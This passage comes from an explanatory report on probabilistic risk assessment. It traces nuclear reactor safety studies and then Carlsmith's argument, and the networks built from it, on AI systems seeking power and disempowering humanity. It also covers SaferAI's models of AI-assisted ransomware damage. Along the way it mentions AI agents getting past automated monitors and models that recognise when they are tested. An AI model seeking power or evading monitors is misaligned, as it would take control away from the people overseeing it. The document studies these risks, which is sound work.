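The table gives the main results for Surry by type of initiating fault.

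| Initiating fault | Faults per million reactor-years | Resulting core melts |
|---|---|---|
| Large break, over 6 inches | 100 | 3 |
| Medium break, 2 to 6 inches | 300 | 6 |
| Small break, half an inch to 2 inches | 1,000 | 20 |
| Loss of power from the grid | 200,000 | 6 |

Regulators had concentrated on the large pipe break, the most dramatic of these faults. But small breaks contributed about seven times as much to the calculated risk, because they were ten times as common and emergency cooling was nearly as likely to fail after a small break as after a large one. At Peach Bottom, most of the risk came from ordinary shutdowns, which happened about ten times a year and each required the cooling systems to work.

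The team then combined the releases with weather records and census data to estimate deaths. The executive summary compared these estimates with those for other dangers and concluded that 100 reactors were about as likely to kill 1,000 people as a meteor was.

### The Lewis committee and Three Mile Island

These comparisons drew heavy criticism, and in 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the method sound and the best available. They could not tell whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low, but they were certain its error bounds were "greatly understated". Their reasons included thin data, poor statistics and the difficulty of quantifying common-cause failures. Lewis also said on television,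 in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, that Rasmussen had understated the uncertainty but that the group had no reason to think he had understated the risk.

Some of the errors probably made the estimate too high, such as giving operators little credit for improvising during an accident. Others could have made it too low, and the hardest of these to assess was incompleteness, a form of structural uncertainty. A tree contains only the failures its makers thought of, and Lewis and colleagues pointed out that nobody can prove a tree is complete.

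Later work supported them. A Nuclear Regulatory Commission study of five plants listed failures that engineers had recognised less well in 1975, including leaking seals on the reactor coolant pumps and further dependencies between systems. It also found new ways for a plant to recover. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group, objected that plant risk assessments assume full compliance with safety rules and no design problems, although plants report more than a thousand violations and hundreds of design problems a year. This objection applies only partly to the 1975 study, because Rasmussen's team checked the design of selected components and raised some failure rates as a result.

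The Commission responded in January 1979 with a statement that its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979). It withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary and said that it no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable. But it still allowed staff to use the trees to compare designs or rank accident sequences, provided they took account of the review group's criticisms.

Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped, a relief valve stuck open and leaked coolant, and operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. The containment building held, and little radioactivity escaped.

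The study's ranking of causes proved more useful than its overall probability. Rasmussen's team had not analysed the make of reactor at Three Mile Island or predicted the accident there, but they had identified shutdown events, small leaks and human error as major sources of risk, and the accident combined all three. Six months before it, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the Commission's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this finding.

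### The estimate against the later record

US power reactors have now run for more than 4,500 reactor-years, with one core-melt accident since the study. At a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the expected number of accidents is about 0.2, and the chance of at least one is about one in five. At the upper bound, the expected number is between one and two. One accident is too few to tell which rate is closer to the truth.

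The worldwide record is larger but harder to interpret. Water-cooled reactors of the general type the team studied have run for roughly 15,000 reactor-years, and four of their cores have melted, one at Three Mile Island and three at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011. This count excludes Chernobyl, which had a very different design. The rate is about 1 melted core per 3,750 reactor-years, five times the central estimate and just within the upper bound. If the three Fukushima meltdowns are counted as one accident, the rate is 1 accident per 7,500 reactor-years, nearly three times the central estimate.

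The two counts differ because of a common-cause failure. One tsunami flooded the backup power supplies of several reactors at Fukushima, so the three meltdowns were not independent. Most of the world's reactors also differ from Surry and Peach Bottom, and many changed after 1979. The record suggests that the central estimate was roughly right for reactors worldwide, though somewhat low.

The US power industry had thought the study was more likely to overstate the risk than understate it. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, a reply from the industry's research institute, argued that the results were probably quite pessimistic and could be too optimistic by a factor of 4 at most.

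### Learning from near misses

Testing a model by waiting for meltdowns is slow and costly. Engineers can learn more quickly from precursors, which are incidents that complete some but not all of the steps towards an accident. To analyse one, they set the probability of each failure that occurred to 1, leave the other probabilities unchanged, and run the trees again. The result is the probability that the incident would have ended in core damage.

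In the two-pump example, suppose one pump fails when the plant needs it and the other works. Once the first had failed, the chance of losing all cooling was 1% if failures are independent and about 11% if a tenth of them have a shared cause. Over 100 failures of the first pump, the independent model predicts that the second also fails about once, and the shared-cause model predicts about 11 times. Maintenance records can therefore show which model is wrong without any core melting.

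Rasmussen's team was able to try this early, after a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975 burned through electrical cables and disabled much of the cooling equipment. The team had previously judged fires to be a minor risk. They estimated how close the fire had come to causing a core melt and concluded that fires added about 1 core melt per 100,000 reactor-years, a fifth of the total from other causes. They took this as support for their original judgment, but warned that one fire might not be typical. Lewis and colleagues remained unconvinced that fires mattered so little.

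Precursors help only if someone acts on them. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and operators cut back the emergency cooling, but they noticed the open valve in time. The operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania did not learn of the lesson, and they later responded to a stuck valve in much the same way. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, gives a similar example from the oil industry, where the crew of the BP well that blew out in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010 had ignored several near misses.

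The Nuclear Regulatory Commission began analysing accident precursors systematically after the Lewis report. The Commission says that risk assessment based on event and fault trees now has a major role in its decisions, alongside engineering judgment.

### Does AI stand where nuclear safety stood before 1975?

Some advocates of quantitative AI risk assessment argue that AI companies rely on qualitative thresholds, much as nuclear regulators once relied on the strength of physical barriers. They say an imperfect first calculation would start the same process of criticism and improvement that the Reactor Safety Study started. Models of AI-assisted cyberattacks already borrow the study's approach.

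Part of this argument is sound. Anyone who draws an event tree has to state what must go wrong and in what order, so critics can dispute a particular branch. This is useful even without good numbers. Lewis and colleagues recommended mapping accident sequences where data were poor, without putting numbers on what nobody could quantify. Precursor analysis could also be applied to AI. A company could record every case in which an AI agent got past an automated monitor, and whether a human reviewer then caught it, which would measure how often the two safeguards fail together.

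But nuclear engineers in 1972 had most of the inputs and needed an accepted way to combine them, while AI researchers have the method but lack many of the inputs, starting with a bounded design. Rasmussen's team could discard more than 99% of the possible sequences because they knew what connected to what, and because every large release had to pass through a core melt. They warned that this kind of reduction might not work for other technologies. Touzet and colleagues, who favour adapting the trees to AI, acknowledge that developers have no complete blueprint of a model's internal logic. No one has identified an event that every AI catastrophe must pass through, either.

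Failure data are a further difficulty for AI. A pump in a chemical plant is a fair guide to a similar pump in a reactor, and Paté-Cornell notes that the US Navy's submarine reactors provided experience for the first nuclear power plants. A pump also behaves the same way whether or not it is being inspected, which is not true of an AI model that recognises a test. Reactor designs changed slowly, but the Reactor Safety Study still advised against extending its results beyond 100 reactors and about five years. AI companies replace their leading models within months.

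Deliberate action is probably the most serious obstacle to calculating AI risk this way. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission left sabotage out of the calculated odds because Rasmussen's team found no convincing way to estimate its probability. An attacker looks for the weakest combination of safeguards, so failure rates from normal operation are of little use in estimating the odds of an attack. Many AI risks resemble sabotage more than a broken pipe, because a person misusing a model, or the model itself, could be looking for weaknesses.

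The analogy is therefore strongest for a single AI deployment with a fixed set of tools, permissions and monitors, where engineers can list the safeguards and record how they fail. It is much weaker for loss of control across a whole society, where nobody has mapped the parts of the system and how they connect.

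## Carlsmith's six premises and the networks built from them

An analyst without a detailed model of how society works can still write down a sequence of events that would end in catastrophe and estimate the chance of each. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) does this for a catastrophe in which AI systems permanently take power from humanity by 2070. Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, gave each of his six premises a credence, a number for how strongly he believed it, and multiplied the six credences together.

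### The six premises

The argument is about AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what power over people would allow them to do. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

His premises, with the original credences, are that by 2070:

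1. It will become possible and affordable to build APS systems (65%).
2. There will be strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in this way and together cause over $1 trillion of damage (65%).
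5. The power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%).
6. This will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be (95%).

Each credence after the first assumes that the earlier premises are true, so the chain rule applies:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05, or 5%

Carlsmith based his credences on argument and judgment. For the first premise, he drew on forecasts of AI progress by colleagues and other experts. For the fourth, he expected smaller accidents, or "warning shots", to come first and provoke some response, but he was pessimistic about international cooperation. He wrote that he had not thought very much about the sixth premise.

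In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without publishing new credences for the separate premises. He had already described the original figure as unstable. His low and high values for the premises gave products ranging from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. He gave numbers anyway because he thought they would make disagreements more productive than phrases like "significant risk".

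### Three sets of answers

Others have since given their own probabilities for the six premises. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that has long warned of AI catastrophe, gave his in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. The forecasting company Good Judgment asked its superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, to estimate the probabilities too. Carlsmith published their results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

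| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Soares | Superforecasters, May 2023 (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible | 65% | 85% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build | 40% | 90% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 40% |
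| Product of the six | 5% | 69% | 0.2% |
| Separate overall estimate | – | 77% | 1% |

Soares's 77% comes from a shorter version of the argument with three premises, to which he gave 85%, 95% and 95%. He thought even 77% was probably too low.

Every column uses the same formula, so the differences come entirely from the inputs. Soares's product is about 330 times that of the superforecasters.

The breakdown does show where people disagree. The superforecasters' probabilities for the first three premises multiply to twice Carlsmith's figure, but their probabilities for the last three multiply to 0.5%, compared with his 25%. They therefore disagree mainly about what happens after companies deploy dangerous systems, rather than about whether anyone will build them.

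Soares and Carlsmith also disagreed about the later premises. Soares thought a warning shot was unlikely because few AI systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone. He also expected society to waste any warning it got, as he believed it had wasted the lessons of COVID-19. Carlsmith replied that an AI system that killed 50 million people would probably provoke research bans and intense international cooperation, citing the reactions to Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Both relied on historical analogy, and neither named a measurement that would settle the disagreement, whereas the ozone modellers knew that measuring hydroxyl would narrow their forecasts.

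Measurement would not settle the sixth premise, that disempowerment would ruin humanity's future. The answer depends partly on what makes a future good, and Carlsmith considers the question largely philosophical. But replacing his 95% estimate with the superforecasters' 40% cuts the final probability by more than half.

Some of the spread may come from wording. The superforecasters gave an 80% chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070, but only a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by then. The terms are defined differently, so the answers are compatible, but Carlsmith doubted that the definitions justified so large a gap.

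Carlsmith lowered his own estimate only somewhat in response to the superforecasters, because their written arguments had not persuaded him. Splitting the question into premises made it possible to compare opinions but did not bring them much closer together. There was almost as little direct evidence on the smaller questions as on the original one.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Some critics think that multiplying the probabilities of successive steps makes the answer too low. Their standard example comes from August 2015, when the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave each stage a 50% chance, which put Trump's chance of winning the nomination at about 2%. After Trump had passed four stages, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the remaining two, while prediction markets gave 74%.

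Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, names three errors that this style of reasoning invites:

- People fail to update enough on the earlier stages. A candidate who has won four contests is probably stronger than anyone thought, which makes the fifth win likelier too. Even forecasters who know this find it hard to imagine how much their views would change.
- They overlook other routes to the outcome that skip one of the stages.
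- They avoid extreme probabilities. If every stage gets a middling number, a long enough list can make anything look improbable.

Soares illustrated the third error with numbers. If a cautious person gives each premise roughly even odds, six premises give a combined probability of 1 in 64, or about 1.6%, while three give 1 in 8, or 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worried that it was mostly a result of the format.

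Carlsmith had anticipated the objection and included a version with three premises. Its credences were 65%, 35% and 20%, which also multiply to about 5%. If having more premises lowered the estimate, halving their number should have raised it. But the matching result is weak evidence against the objection, because he deliberately kept the two versions consistent.

Yudkowsky's other example was a calculation by the blogger Jeff Kaufman of the chance that doctors could one day revive a frozen body. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that he had made every estimate conditional on the earlier ones. He accepted that conditioning is difficult, but pointed out that businesses use the same method to predict how many people who see an advertisement will buy the product, and that it works better than guessing the total. Those businesses can count how many customers pass each stage,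 which nobody can do for an AI takeover. Kaufman's example therefore supports multiplying the probabilities of stages when there are data for each stage.

There is also evidence of the opposite bias. In a 1974 passage that the website Farnam Street quotes, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman reports that people tend to overestimate the chance that several things will all happen, because they start from the probability of a single step and don't reduce it enough. On this view, direct estimates of a long chain's probability are too high, and multiplying the probabilities of its steps corrects the error.

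The superforecasters' direct estimate of 1% was five times the product of their median answers on the six premises. They may have given the premises probabilities that were too low, as Yudkowsky would expect, or made the direct estimate too high, as Kahneman would expect. The gap may also be purely statistical, because the product of the median answers can differ from the median of the products calculated separately for each forecaster.

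Carlsmith's main reply was that arguments differ in how many separate things they require. For someone to win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats them, several unlikely things must happen, so multiplying is the right way to estimate the chance. He thought the premises of an argument should be separate only where the things they describe are separate in reality. If one underlying factor, such as general incompetence in society's response, would make several premises true together, he thought it should become its own premise. This is reasonable advice, but a factor that affects three of the six premises is hard to fit into a list.

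### Other routes to catastrophe, and to safety

The second of Yudkowsky's errors became a separate objection, that the risk is disjunctive, meaning that any one of several conditions would be enough to produce it. Carlsmith's list is conjunctive, meaning that every premise must hold. He acknowledged that its product is a lower bound, because a takeover could happen even if one of the premises were false. For example, someone might deploy a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity without any strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

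Soares thought this was far too little and suggested applying the same format to survival. In his illustration, humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem turns out to be fairly easy, and researchers take it seriously and work on it competently. A cautious person might give these 50%, 75% and 60%:

0.50 × 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.225

The chance of survival is then at most 22.5%, and the chance of catastrophe is at least 77.5%. These numbers are as moderate as Carlsmith's but lead to nearly the opposite conclusion. Rephrasing Carlsmith's own premises in positive terms would leave his estimate unchanged, because a 5% chance that all six are true is the same as a 95% chance that at least one is false.

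Carlsmith's six premises are together sufficient for a catastrophe, so multiplying their probabilities gives a minimum for the risk. Multiplying the probabilities of Soares's three conditions gives a maximum for the probability of survival only if survival requires all three. Carlsmith doubted that it does, since a mediocre research community might solve an easy version of the problem, and humanity might survive with less than 20 years to prepare.

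Eli Lifland made a related complaint in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He thought that asking how humanity could avoid a catastrophe leads to lower risk estimates than asking how it could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. This matters because humanity could avoid disaster until 2070 and still be in danger.

Listing many routes to a disaster can also inflate its estimated probability. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* calls this the mirror image of Yudkowsky's multiple-stage fallacy. Suppose there are ten independent routes to a disaster, each with a true probability of 1%. The chance of at least one occurring is about 10%. If an analyst is reluctant to go below 5% and assigns that probability to all ten, the estimate rises to about 40%.

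So neither format is neutral, and the better one depends on how the world works. If many independent developers could each cause a catastrophe, we survive only through a long run of successes. But if institutions usually notice trouble and improvise, many things have to go wrong before a catastrophe happens. To represent both cases, a model would need to let one cause affect several steps and let several routes lead to the same outcome.

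### A Bayesian network with three nodes

Bayesian networks can do both. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) recounts that the computer scientist Judea Pearl formalised them as a language for reasoning about probability. People now use them for tasks ranging from medical diagnosis to intelligence analysis. Each node in the network is a variable, often a statement that is either true or false. An arrow runs from one node to another that depends directly on it, and the arrows cannot form a loop. A node with no incoming arrows needs a single probability. Every other node needs a table with a probability for each combination of its parents' values, where its parents are the nodes whose arrows point to it.

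Toby Pilditch, a specialist in modelling uncertain reasoning, gives a small example network in *Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration*. Its two parent nodes, "AGI is feasible" (30%) and "there is an incentive to build it" (60%), both point to "someone builds it".

| Feasible? | Incentive? | Chance that someone builds it |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 90% |
| Yes | No | 5% |
| No | Yes or no | 0% |

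To find the overall chance, the program multiplies along each row and adds the results:

- Feasible, with an incentive: 0.30 × 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.162
- Feasible, without an incentive: 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.006
- Not feasible: 0
- Total: 0.168, or about 17%

We can also use the network to reason from effects to causes. If someone has built AGI, the probability that there was an incentive rises from 60% to 0.162 / 0.168, or 96%.

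This helps with the first error on Yudkowsky's list. Suppose we added a fourth node, "a company deploys it", that also depends on the incentive, and that a company deploys a finished system 80% of the time if there is an incentive and 20% if not. Someone working step by step might still use 60% for the incentive, which gives a 56% chance of deployment after building and about 9% overall. But a world in which someone has built AGI almost certainly had an incentive to build it. With the updated 96%, the chance of deployment is about 78%, and the overall figure is 13%. The program makes this adjustment automatically, whereas a person has to remember it.

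Pilditch is less convincing when he presents the fall from 24% to 17% as the correction of an error. The answer fell because the two calculations used different probabilities that someone would build a feasible AGI. He had assumed 80% before adding the incentive, but his new table implies only 56% (0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.05). If the inputs had been consistent, both calculations would have given the same result. Drawing the network exposed the contradiction between these two opinions, but gave no reason to prefer either of them.

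### Pilditch's network for AI catastrophe

For the full problem, Pilditch built a network with 11 nodes. Five have no parents, five are intermediate, and the last is a catastrophe caused by a misaligned AGI. He borrowed some of the structure from criminal trials, grouping nodes under means, motive and opportunity, and added whether the AGI exists yet and whether people have an incentive to help it.

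He says he is not an expert on AI, and he took inputs from earlier estimates where he could. He set the chance that affordable computing power would suffice for AGI by 2070 at 65%, and gave the same figure for a workable design. For other nodes, he weighed arguments on both sides and chose a value, such as a 20% chance that the systems in which people install an AGI would be vulnerable enough for it to cause a catastrophe.

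A Monte Carlo simulation then ran the network 10,000 times for each year. The average probability of catastrophe was 1.68% by 2070, with a standard deviation of 1.25 percentage points, and 6.53% by 2100. Assuming someone has built AGI by 2070, the probability of catastrophe by that year was 5.32%.

Those two figures for 2070 imply a chance of about 32% that anyone builds AGI by then. This seems low given the sources Pilditch used, and double counting may be part of the reason. Carlsmith's 65% was for APS systems being possible and affordable, which covers both a workable design and enough computing power. Pilditch's network splits these into two independent nodes, each at 65%, so the chance of both is only 42%. Critics objected to the same assumption of independence in the list of six premises, though it is easier to find in a network than in an essay.

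The standard deviation covers only part of the uncertainty. Pilditch gave all five starting nodes the same uncertainty for 2070, 14.16 percentage points, and used the same arrows in every run. He also left out any effect of one year on the next, so an accident in 2040 could not change how carefully people behave in 2050. The ozone models, by contrast, calculated each step from the state of the atmosphere at the previous step.

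### Disagreement as a second layer

The Modelling Transformative AI Risk project (MTAIR) began with a conceptual map of the main hypotheses in the debate and how they affect one another. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes a working model of Carlsmith's argument that project members built later. The model runs in Analytica, where users can open each node, read its definition and change its value with a slider. They can also combine the result with "outside view" considerations, such as the poor record of past predictions of doom, and choose how much weight each gets.

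At its core, the MTAIR model still multiplies six probabilities. Its main addition is a way to represent disagreement about them. Open Philanthropy had asked a group of reviewers for their own six numbers, and their answers varied widely. For each premise, the model fits a curve to those answers and draws values from it at random, which produces a distribution for the probability of catastrophe. In one version, half of that distribution lies below 1% and a tenth lies above 15%.

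This second layer can lower the median estimate of risk. When the MTAIR team started from Carlsmith's numbers and steadily increased the uncertainty around them, the median fell from 5% to about 0.75%. An earlier essay by a pseudonymous writer, Froolow, had concluded from the same effect that the risk was lower than people thought, but the MTAIR team argues that this apparent reduction in risk is an illusion.

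A simplified case with two steps shows why. Suppose half the experts give each step a 10% chance and half give it 90%. If their views on the two steps are unrelated, there are four equally likely products: 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. The median is 9%, but the average is 25%, the same as if everyone had said 50% for both steps. Anyone who needs a single probability should use the average. If the experts were instead estimating the chances of two successes that survival requires, the same disagreement would raise the median risk.

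But the average does change if views on the two steps are related. The rule is:

E[xy] = E[x] × E[y] + cov(x, y)

E means the average, and the covariance, cov, is positive when people who give a high number for one step also give a high number for the other. In the example, if the pessimists about the first step are also the pessimists about the second, each person's product is either 1% or 81%, and the average is 41%. The MTAIR model sets the covariance to zero, although its builders think it probably isn't zero. The model therefore includes how much experts disagree about each premise, but not whether the same experts are pessimistic throughout.

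Participants in a workshop on the model found that the trillion dollars of damage in the fourth premise did not fit a quiet takeover through persuasion and economic pressure. They also noted that the third premise leaves open whether other, well-behaved AI systems would be available for defence. To estimate the fourth premise properly, an expert would have to average over several very different worlds, and so would still face most of the original problem.

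### A tree with exclusive branches

A group at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, tried to avoid disputes over structure altogether. Herrington (2026), in *We made a map of the doom debate*, describes their tree, which relies on a rule that holds for any event E and any condition A:

P(E) = P(A) × P(E | A) + P(not A) × P(E | not A)

E might be human extinction within 30 years, and A might be that AI makes extinction more likely. For example, if A has an 80% probability, and extinction has a 10% probability if A is true and 2% if it is false, the total probability of extinction is 8.4%. The tree then splits the worlds where AI adds to the danger by whether most of the danger comes from one AI or several. It splits the single-AI worlds by whether that AI has an internal model of the catastrophe it is causing, and then by whether it expects the catastrophe to happen.

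The branches are exclusive and cover every possibility, so adding them up can't miss a route or count one twice, which answers the disjunction objection. The website also calculates how much changing any single number would change the total, and how much closer two people's totals would be if one adopted the other's view on a particular branch. Users can also enter ranges, but the recommended setting draws each value independently and so ignores correlated errors.

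Everyone can accept the tree's structure, but it contains almost no claims about AI. The rule would be equally true if AI were harmless. The continuity equation in the ozone models similarly only keeps count of molecules, but its production and loss terms came from measured reactions. The corresponding terms in the tree are probabilities such as "extinction, given danger from several AIs". A single number like this combines the effects of competition, deception, safeguards and government responses without showing how any of them works.

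Readers objected to the choice of branches. Some thought it hardly mattered whether the AI has an internal model of the catastrophe, and wanted the tree to include questions about how fast AI would improve or whether governments would impose a ban. Herrington's group replied that any shared structure will contain parts that some people find meaningless and others find essential. A tree can also reflect its builders' interests. A participant writes in *Are we locked into p(doom)?* that in one version, the branch for AI capabilities had a dozen subdivisions, while the branch for the outside world had two.

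### What the added structure buys

The networks improve on six multiplied numbers because they can represent one cause with many effects, do the conditioning that people find difficult, and show which input matters most to a disagreement. This can help a group make a decision. The MTAIR team cites a long dispute over old oil platforms off California, in which a shared model helped 20 of 22 organisations agree on a plan. But the team observes that AI experts often answer the same question with probabilities as different as 15% and 80%, which is unusual in other fields.

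A more detailed network also needs more probabilities that rest on opinion. A node with two true-or-false parents needs four probabilities in its table, and a node with ten such parents needs 1,024. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* lists the difficulty of filling in these numbers among the main limits of Bayesian networks. The AMTAIR project, described in *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, aims to extract such models from written arguments automatically. That would save labour, but the numbers would still come from the people who wrote the arguments.

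Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, explains that experts rely on their best guesses because there is little empirical evidence about AI catastrophe. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) says that AI risk assessment in general still depends on the assessor's subjective judgment, and recommends checking assessors' predictions against what researchers can observe. None of the networks built on Carlsmith's argument has passed such a check for its final probability.

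Experts can still use evidence through Bayesian updating, which Touzet and colleagues explain as combining an expert's prior belief with new data. Suppose an experiment produces a worrying result that an expert considers twice as likely if Carlsmith's third premise is true as if it is false. The odds on the premise double, from 40:60 to 80:60, so its probability rises from 40% to 57%. If the other five probabilities stay the same, the product of all six rises from 5.1% to 7.3%.

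The factor of two is the expert's opinion, although the arithmetic that follows from it is exact. Another expert might accept the same result but think it only 1.1 times as likely if the premise is true as if it is false, perhaps because the test was artificial or the model detected that it was being tested. For that expert, the product rises only to 5.4%. To measure the factor, researchers would need to know how often such results occur when systems are dangerous and when they are not, and they have no collection of APS systems to count. By contrast, when chemists corrected a reaction rate in the ozone models, modellers put the new value directly into the equations, and the forecast changed by the same amount whatever they believed about the ozone layer.

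The prospects are better for narrower questions, where more of the steps resemble things people have observed. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), for example, already uses Bayesian networks to set risk thresholds for AI-assisted cyberattacks. Even the MTAIR model's defenders do not expect equations to replace judgment for Carlsmith's later premises. In the discussion of *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, one of them compared the chance that a misaligned system causes a disaster to the chance of a war over Taiwan, which analysts estimate with war games and expert opinion. A critic replied that an economist would want a model of how AI companies, regulators and AI systems respond to incentives, and would not accept a survey of experts as a substitute.

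## From benchmark scores to the yearly damage of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are easier to model than an AI takeover, because they happen every day and their victims can count the losses in dollars. Researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, used this to make the fullest attempt so far to estimate damage from AI test scores. Their precedent was the 1975 Reactor Safety Study. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of attack.

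### Four factors and six steps

The models estimate the average yearly damage from one kind of attack by multiplying four factors:

yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

An attempt succeeds only if the attacker completes every step, so the chain rule gives the third factor.

Take an invented case with 100 attackers who each make 10 attempts a year. An attack has three steps, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, and each success costs the victim $1 million:

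100 × 10 × (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5) × $1 million = $100 million a year

If AI raises the probability of each step by a fifth, to 0.6, 0.48 and 0.6, the chance of completing all three rises from 10% to about 17%, and the yearly damage rises to about $173 million. If the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage per success each also rise by a fifth, the yearly damage reaches about $299 million. Modest increases in all six factors can therefore nearly triple the damage, and a test of any single skill would miss this.

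To fill in such a formula for real attacks, the researchers follow six steps:

1. They choose scenarios. Combining types of attacker, target and attack gave 560 possibilities, which they cut to nine with the help of four cybersecurity experts.
2. They break each scenario into factors. The attack steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions under 14 objectives. A step enters the model only if failing at it would end the attack.
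3. They estimate a baseline, the value of each factor when attackers get no useful help from AI.
4. They choose risk indicators, which in these models are scores on two benchmarks.
5. They ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system with a given score. The increase over the baseline is called uplift.
6. They combine the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation.

### A baseline for ransomware

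In a ransomware attack, criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment to release it. Murray and colleagues publish a full baseline for such attacks on small and medium-sized firms by professional groups of about ten people. They assume 10 groups, 200 attempts per group per year, a 6.4% chance of success and about $0.8 million of damage per successful attack. Multiplied together, these figures give roughly $102 million of damage a year.

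Most of the damage is the cost of recovery, at $650,000 per attack. Ransoms add an average of only $165,000, because the researchers assume that 30% of victims pay a ransom of $550,000.

They checked these numbers against the wider criminal economy. At the assumed rates, each group would collect about $2.1 million a year in ransoms. If the roughly 3,000 people they estimate to be in this trade all earned at the same rate per person, the total would be about $600 million. The research company Chainalysis put actual ransom payments worldwide at $813 million in 2024. The two figures are reassuringly close, but the check can't confirm the number of attempts or the success rate separately, because half as many attempts with twice the success rate would give the same total.

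An expert also reviewed each baseline. To test whether such reviews catch mistakes, Murray and colleagues falsified 3 of 12 probabilities, along with the reasons given for those 3, before sending the set to one reviewer. The reviewer objected to all three. This suggests that reviews can catch large errors, though the test involved only one reviewer.

### Turning a benchmark task into a probability

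The researchers considered 24 cybersecurity benchmarks and rejected most of them, often because the benchmarks used multiple-choice questions or relied on another AI model to grade the answers. They kept Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws that people had reported for a reward.

Neither benchmark measures any factor in the formula directly, so experts have to estimate how benchmark performance relates to each one. For each factor, the researchers showed the experts a series of benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty and asked roughly this question: if attackers have full access to an AI system, and this is the hardest task it can reliably solve (more than nine times in ten), what is the chance that they complete this step of an attack? The experts also had to consider what else such a system could probably do. Because the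 questions are about levels of ability rather than particular products, the answers can in principle be reused for new models.

The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine took part. Each made 50 sets of estimates, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of difficulty. A set consisted of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them. The experts then discussed their reasons in an online workshop run by superforecasters, and estimated everything again. SaferAI estimates that this process takes eight weeks and about $10,000 per scenario. Human experts therefore estimated the uplift for only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against small and medium-sized firms.

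Their discussion showed that some of the factors have little to do with solving a hacking puzzle. Several experts thought the main barrier to entering the ransomware business was not technical, since criminal networks may demand a deposit and victims have to believe the threat. Others doubted that groups would attack more often even if AI let them, because more attacks would draw more police attention. The experts also disagreed about whether an AI system that is good at hacking would be better at negotiating a ransom. The model still uses Cybench to estimate the size of the ransom, although Murray and colleagues say ransom size probably has little to do with either benchmark.

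Placing an actual AI system on this scale requires another approximation. The best system listed for BountyBench in late 2025 had solved five tasks, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 from easiest to hardest. Those ranks add up to 113. The numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would exceed 113, so the researchers treated the system as able to solve the first 14 tasks. They therefore credited it with 12 tasks it had failed, but not with the three hardest tasks it had solved. The researchers also estimated the order of difficulty, largely with a language model.

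A benchmark can also become saturated, meaning that a model solves every task. The method then gives that model the same estimate as any better one. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the Cybench tasks in May 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of those it attempted in late 2025. The best BountyBench score at that time was 12.5%. These scores are too old to show whether the two benchmarks still distinguish between the leading models of 2026. SaferAI is now adding other indicators, including tests in simulated computer networks and records of real incidents.

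### One expert at a time

For each factor, the researchers fit a probability distribution to an expert's answers. Probabilities get a beta distribution, which always stays between 0 and 1. Quantities such as the number of attackers get a related distribution called PERT, whose average is:

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

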